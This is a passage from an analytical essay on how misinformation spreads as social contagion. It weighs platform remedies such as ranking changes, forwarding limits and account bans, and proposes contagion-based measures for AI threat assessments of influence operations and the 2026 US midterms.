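A platform could address this by counting coordinated endorsements as one when it ranks posts. In the earlier SimSoM example, one account's 64 shares of the water rumor raised a parent's chance of choosing it from 6.7 to 82 percent. Counting separate accounts instead of shares would return that chance to 6.7 percent. An operator could switch to 64 accounts, and the platform would have to recognize that they act together. But forty parents who share a school's closure notice within ten minutes may look equally coordinated.

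Platforms could also try to change whom people follow. Truong and colleagues suggest warning users when they follow accounts that post low-quality content. The closest field evidence is discouraging. In *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), an experiment with followers of misinformation accounts, nudges did not change whom participants followed.

### Changing how feeds rank posts

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the ranking system that X published in 2023 and tested changes to it. The system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5.

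Suppose the system predicts the following reactions to the water rumor and to the company's explanation.

| | Like | Repost | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor | 10% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.107 |
| Explanation | 4% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.098 |

The rumor ranks higher because its likes and reposts make up for its lack of replies. Li and Gao found a similar difference between sources in tweets from the 2024 US election. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of engagement for those linking to low-credibility sites and 46 percent for those linking to high-credibility sites.

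A higher weight for replies would reverse the order in this example, but a rumor with enough likes could still overtake the explanation. In Li and Gao's simulations, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to others, and sometimes increased it. Exposure did shift away from low-credibility posts when the system reduced the score of any post whose predicted replies and quotes fell below a threshold, regardless of its likes. This did not reduce total engagement or the exposure of mainstream posts. X later took a different approach, cutting the weight of a reply to 5 in August 2026 while still adding the parts together.

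Li and Gao judged credibility by the website a post links to, so their result is weak evidence about rumors with no link. Replies are also an imperfect sign of thought. Many people would reply to an alarming post about infants just to ask whether it was true, and AI agents can easily write replies. A notice to boil water might get many reposts but few replies, so the requirement could hold back an urgent message.

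A platform could also stop ranking posts by predicted engagement and show them in chronological order. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) fits a model to Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022 that separates what users see from how they respond. In their simulations, a chronological feed, accuracy prompts and advance warnings about misinformation each modestly reduced retweets. Only the chronological feed made users' attention more diverse and their audiences less separate.

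Reducing the separation between groups does not necessarily slow a falsehood. In Törnberg's simulations, a story spread best when a cluster was moderately separate from the rest of the network, so mixing a very isolated group with everyone else could help its stories spread beyond it. Pisani and colleagues modeled retweets of politicians and news outlets, not chains of sharing between ordinary users, and they did not distinguish true posts from false ones.

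In an experiment published in 2023, Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. They found that reshares amplify political news but have no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. Everyone else on Facebook could still reshare as before, so the experiment could not show what would happen if a platform lowered the reproduction number for all its users.

The remedies differ widely in how directly researchers have tested them.

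| Measure | Tested | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Simulations; experiments on stated sharing | Its effect on whole cascades on a real platform |
| Forwarding limits | Simulations; observation of WhatsApp groups | How much less misinformation people see because of them |
| Verification and takedowns of fake accounts | Simulations of infiltration, but not of the remedies | That fewer fake accounts would mean fewer apparent sources |
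| Limits on automated posting | Simulations of flooding, but not of the limits | That the limits would hold against many accounts |
| Hidden engagement counts | An experiment on headlines, with no reliable effect | An effect through ranking |
| Ranking that discounts coordinated endorsements | No direct test | That platforms can tell coordination from real agreement |
| A minimum of predicted replies | Simulation of X's 2023 system | That it would work once operators adapt |

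### Several modest measures together

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) examines how much such measures could slow the spread when combined. The researchers fitted a model to 454 bursts of misinformation about the 2020 US election, totaling about 10 million Twitter posts. In the model, each post adds to a topic's "virality" according to the poster's number of followers. Virality fades with time, and its current level determines how many posts appear in the next five minutes. The researchers then changed the model to represent each measure.

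| Measure | Fall in total posts |
|---|---|
| Remove everything about a false claim after 30 minutes | 94% |
| Remove everything after four hours | 56% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45% |
| Prompts that cut sharing by 10% | 26% |
| Prompts that cut sharing by 20% | 40% |
| Ban verified accounts after three incidents | 13% |
| Modest combination | 53% |
| More aggressive combination | 63% |

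The first three figures assume that a platform acts on every false claim, which no platform could do. In the modest combination, the platform cuts the virality of 5 percent of the content by 10 percent after two hours and later removes a fifth of that content. Prompts reduce sharing by 10 percent. Accounts Twitter had already removed stay banned, and verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers face a ban after three incidents. The combination reduced posts by about twice as much as the prompts alone.

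Measures that apply to only 5 percent of the content can reduce the total by only about 5 percent on average, even if they work perfectly. Most of the 53 percent reduction must therefore come from the prompts and the account bans. The bans raise the greatest free speech concerns, since a person who shares three misleading stories in good faith would lose their account.

The 10 percent cut in virality can also reduce posting by much more than 10 percent, because the number of posts in the model grows exponentially with virality. If virality has raised posting a hundredfold, the cut reduces the next interval's posts by about 37 percent. Showing a topic to 10 percent fewer people would not have the same effect.

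The researchers treated sharing as simple contagion and left out the network, arguing that a single source is enough for a retweet and that ranking systems hide who sees whose posts. The model reproduced the size of the bursts well, but nobody has tested the measures together on a real platform. If some people wait for several sources, the measures might work better than predicted, because each would also reduce the number of people who see enough sources to share the post.

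Later changes have made the 53 percent figure less reliable as a forecast. The model measures exposure by follower counts, but in the system that X published in 2023, about half of the posts considered for a user's main feed came from accounts the user did not follow. Evidence on account bans has also been less encouraging than the simulation. Twitter introduced a "five strikes" rule in March 2021 and removed several prominent accounts that repeatedly broke its policy on medical misinformation, yet *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* concludes that its moderation in that period was ineffective. Generative AI probably weakens bans further, because an operator can now easily give a replacement account a believable history, although a banned pundit still needs years to rebuild an audience.

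## What should an AI threat assessment measure?

The right mix of prompts, forwarding limits and account removals depends especially on how many accounts people hear a falsehood from and how readily they pass it on. The assessments that experts, AI companies and election researchers published in 2026 contain little of this information. Most count operators, incidents, spending or views, or test how persuasive a model is. In this section, adoption means sharing, except in the epidemic model, where it means believing.

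### Experts and AI companies

According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of general-purpose AI research by international experts, found that AI-generated content measurably changes people's beliefs in experiments, and that content from models with more computing power does so more often. The report found little evidence so far that such content manipulates people at scale. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) adds that there is also limited evidence of people sharing it widely. That could mean that people rarely pass such content on, which would be reassuring, or only that few researchers have had the platform records to check.

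AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the model abilities that would call for extra safeguards, but they have disagreed about whether to include persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed it from the risks its framework tracks and left political misuse to its usage rules and investigators. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. A test against that threshold would measure how much a model changes the beliefs and behavior of the person it is talking to. A model could score low on such a test and still write a water rumor that spreads widely, because people reshare posts for many reasons besides being persuaded by them.

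OpenAI's reports on the operations it has disrupted are based on what operators did. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines these operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want. This definition leaves out honest mistakes, however far they spread. If a parent misread a maintenance notice and thousands of people forwarded the resulting warning, none of them would appear in such a report.

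Threat reports usually give the size of an operation. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) lists an Iranian campaign's five websites and its fake personas, more than a dozen on X and one on Instagram. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes a later Iranian attempt to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven invented reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. For a claim that spreads by complex contagion, the important number would be how many readers saw it under two or more of the reporters' names.

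An assessor who counted AI-written articles would have missed AI's contribution to the Russian operation, which was to add apparent supporters. The operators were promoting a website that called itself an expert community. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* explains that OpenAI's models did not write the site's articles, some of which were years old or carried the wrong author's name. The models wrote social media posts that directed people to the site and made the operation look more active.

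OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) considers the reach of a China-linked operation against the building of AI data centers in the United States, and found no "meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. Like the operations that Graphika studied, this one probably had a reproduction number close to zero, but "breakout" is a judgment, not a figure that can be compared between operations. The finding fits the view of Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators write and translate more, but that their main problem is getting content in front of people in a credible way. OpenAI can only see what people do with its own products, though, so it would miss an operator running an open-weight model on a private computer.

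### The 2026 midterms

Much of the published evidence on AI in the US midterms concerns spending. By early September, researchers had found at least 164 political ads that campaigns had made or enhanced with AI, backed by just under $80 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They looked for AI disclaimers, news reports about AI ads, and AI visuals in the ads they track, and they consider the count too low. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a total from the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The 2024 figure must have been about $62,000 or less, so the ratio mostly reflects how few campaigns bought such ads that year.

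An AI-made ad isn't necessarily false, and its buyer pays for people to see it, so spending on such ads doesn't measure misinformation or how readily people pass it on.

Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that the ads had not changed how people voted. James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won the Texas Senate race. His win doesn't show how many votes, if any, the deepfakes lost him, because nobody knows what the margin would have been without them. People may have shared the videos widely without changing their votes.

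*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which 8 percent of US adults reported using a chatbot for information about the election. It also describes an audit in which chatbots correctly answered questions about when, where and how to vote about 92 to 95 percent of the time, and less often in Spanish. In the Brennan Center tests that Ahmed describes, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. A voter who asks a chatbot about a fake video may therefore get what looks like another source confirming it. None of this research measured how often people passed on a chatbot's mistakes.

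The most useful report for studying spread follows a single falsehood. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes a Russian operation that researchers call Storm-1516. On a Tuesday in October, an X account created the month before posted two fake videos making accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen suspected bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves, and other accounts then spread those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

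The effect of those 857,000 views depends on how many accounts each person saw the video from. If 857,000 people each saw it once, nobody who needs two sources would have shared it. If about 286,000 people each saw it from all three large accounts, everyone among them who needs three or fewer sources could have shared it.

### What a contagion-based assessment would add

The table lists five quantities that would help to tell such cases apart.

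| Quantity | How to measure it | Who measures it now |
|---|---|---|
| Separate apparent sources per claim | Count the accounts from which each reader saw the claim, then count again with all accounts under one operator as one | Platforms have the records, but none of the assessments above includes the figure |
| Adoption thresholds | Show randomly chosen people the same claim from one, two or more sources; repeat the test on each new AI model | Researchers, mostly for products, policies and harmless hashtags |
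| Reproduction number | Count the further shares that each share causes in the first few rounds | Researchers, for past topics; threat reports give views or a judgment about breakout |
| Share of AI agents among accounts | Audit a random sample of the accounts that ordinary users follow | Researchers estimate the share of bots, with large errors; none of the assessments above counts AI agents |
| Correction delay | Time the gap between the first post and the first visible correction, and count the claims that never get one | Researchers, for Community Notes and professional fact-checks |

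To find out whether a rumor could sustain itself, an assessor has to measure its reproduction number, the average number of further shares each share causes, in the early rounds, while most of the audience has yet to see it. The average over a finished cascade is always below 1, because every share except the original posts came from an earlier share. This is true even of a rumor that doubled every hour until it ran out of people. If 100 accounts started the water rumor and it ended with 4,000 shares, the average share caused 3,900 ÷ 4,000, or 0.975, further shares.

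The number of AI agents matters less than how many of them each person follows. If 5 percent of the accounts that parents follow are agents, about 9 percent of parents with ten contacts could hear a rumor from two or more agents. If 10 percent are agents, about 26 percent could. An assessor would also need to know the agents' own thresholds, which vary with the model and its instructions.

Correction delay is the easiest of the five to measure, because posts and notes carry timestamps. An average delay leaves out claims that nobody corrects, which were the great majority of the false midterm claims NewsGuard checked on X. The share of claims with a visible correction within 12 hours would be a better measure, and it would also show the effect of recent changes. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking with notes by users. According to sources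 in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026), federal cooperation with states and industry had weakened before the midterms. Both changes could plausibly delay corrections, but measuring by how much requires a record of earlier delays.

### From spread to harm

None of the five quantities measures harm. *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation* (DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) connects them to harm by simulating how vaccine misinformation on Twitter could worsen an epidemic.

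The researchers started with almost 26 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines that about 2 million US users posted between January and September 2021. They counted anyone who had shared a link to a low-credibility site as misinformed. They then assumed that anyone who had retweeted at least φ misinformed accounts became misinformed too, and tried every value of φ from one to 20. They applied this rule only once, so newly misinformed people did not go on to convince others.

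Next they built a network of physical contacts among about 20 million simulated people, a tenth of the population of 341 counties. Each county had its real split between Republican and Democratic voters and a share of misinformed people based on its Twitter users. They used phone location data to set how often people from different counties met, and people had 25 contacts on average. The simulation began with 100 infected people, all misinformed, and ran for 100 days. Infected people took five days to recover on average. The daily chance of transmission through a contact was 100 percent for misinformed people, who took no precautions, and 1 percent for everyone else.

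With a threshold of one instead of 20, the peak came about two weeks earlier and was six times as high, with another 9 percent of the population infected at that point. Over the whole epidemic, another 14 percent of the population caught the disease. DeVerna and colleagues call this a 32 percent increase, so the total must have risen from about 44 percent to 58 percent. Scaled to the United States, that is nearly 47 million more people infected and more than $143 billion in added health care costs.

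These numbers are an upper bound under extreme assumptions, as the researchers make clear, and should not be read as a forecast. At a threshold of one, a person counts as misinformed after retweeting even an accurate post about vaccines from an account that once shared a bad link. The two transmission rates differ by a factor of 100, and no real disease spreads through every daily contact. The model also assumes that exposure to misinformation causes risky behavior, which some experimental evidence supports, and that nobody becomes more careful when neighbors fall ill.

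The disease does a lot of damage even if nobody is misinformed. An ordinary person has a 1 percent chance of infecting each of 25 contacts on each of five days, so they infect about 1.25 people on average at the start of an epidemic. That is enough that the disease could spread slowly.

The model still shows that the number of shares alone is a poor measure of harm, which also depends on who becomes misinformed and whom they meet. In a simplified version, the researchers found that having misinformed people meet each other more and others less could protect the rest of the population but might lead to more infections among the misinformed. Someone assessing the water rumor would similarly want to know whether it had reached parents of newborns who might switch to unsafe well water, or mostly people without children.

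### Why small changes are hard to read

Lowering a threshold can change almost nothing or a great deal, as with Watts's cascade condition. In DeVerna and colleagues' data, few additional people became misinformed at any threshold above ten, so lowering the threshold from 20 to 11 would hardly affect the epidemic. At a threshold of one, everyone who had been exposed became misinformed. An assessor who saw only the change from 20 to 11 might wrongly conclude that people's resistance to falsehoods doesn't matter.

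The same problem arises over time. Suppose an operator adds one convincing account a month to a parents' group whose members share a rumor only after seeing it from three sources. Reports for the first two months would show no effect, but in the third month the whole group could share the rumor.

Measurements also become less reliable near the boundary. Suppose each share causes a Poisson-distributed number of further shares. The table shows the cascades that follow from a single post.

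| Reproduction number | Average total shares | Standard deviation | Cascades needed to estimate the average to within about 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 400 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 900 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 1,900 |

Real cascades vary more than this because a few accounts have enormous followings, so an assessor would need to observe even more cascades. A handful of case studies can't show whether a platform's reproduction number is 0.8 or 0.95. But growing variation could be a warning. If the average cascade stays small while the largest ones keep getting larger, the reproduction number may be approaching 1.

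Findings from 2026 include little evidence of manipulation at scale and ads that did not sway voters. An assessor would expect these results if AI-made falsehoods were mostly harmless, but also if they were just short of the boundary beyond which they spread widely.

A serious weakness of the second reading is that nobody has located such a boundary for falsehoods on a real platform. The sharp jumps come from models in which the modeler chose the thresholds. A real network may respond gradually if some people share after one source while others never share. Records of who shared what rarely show whether reinforcement or something else caused the sharing. Someone who believes in a hidden boundary could also explain every uneventful election as a step toward it, and no evidence would count against that belief.

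Assessments of operators at least measure something that people have observed. OpenAI can identify the accounts it banned, and researchers traced the October videos from one new account through 15 suspected bots to three large ones. Platforms can also act directly on such findings by removing accounts, whereas they cannot change people's thresholds for adopting a claim. Counting the sources behind each claim requires detailed records of what people read, which platforms have good privacy reasons not to hand over.

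I think this argument justifies keeping investigations of operators at the center of threat assessments for now, but not leaving out all five quantities. Correction delay and the early reproduction number are useful whether or not a sharp boundary exists. Assessors could also make their forecasts testable by publishing them before an election. For example, they could predict how much further claims will spread when several fake accounts reach the same people.

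Investigators could themselves supply much of the missing evidence on apparent sources. When a platform removes a network of fake accounts, it could publish how many users had followed one, two, or at least three of them. These totals would not reveal what any individual read. For the October videos, the totals would help show whether the three large accounts had reached separate audiences or the same people.
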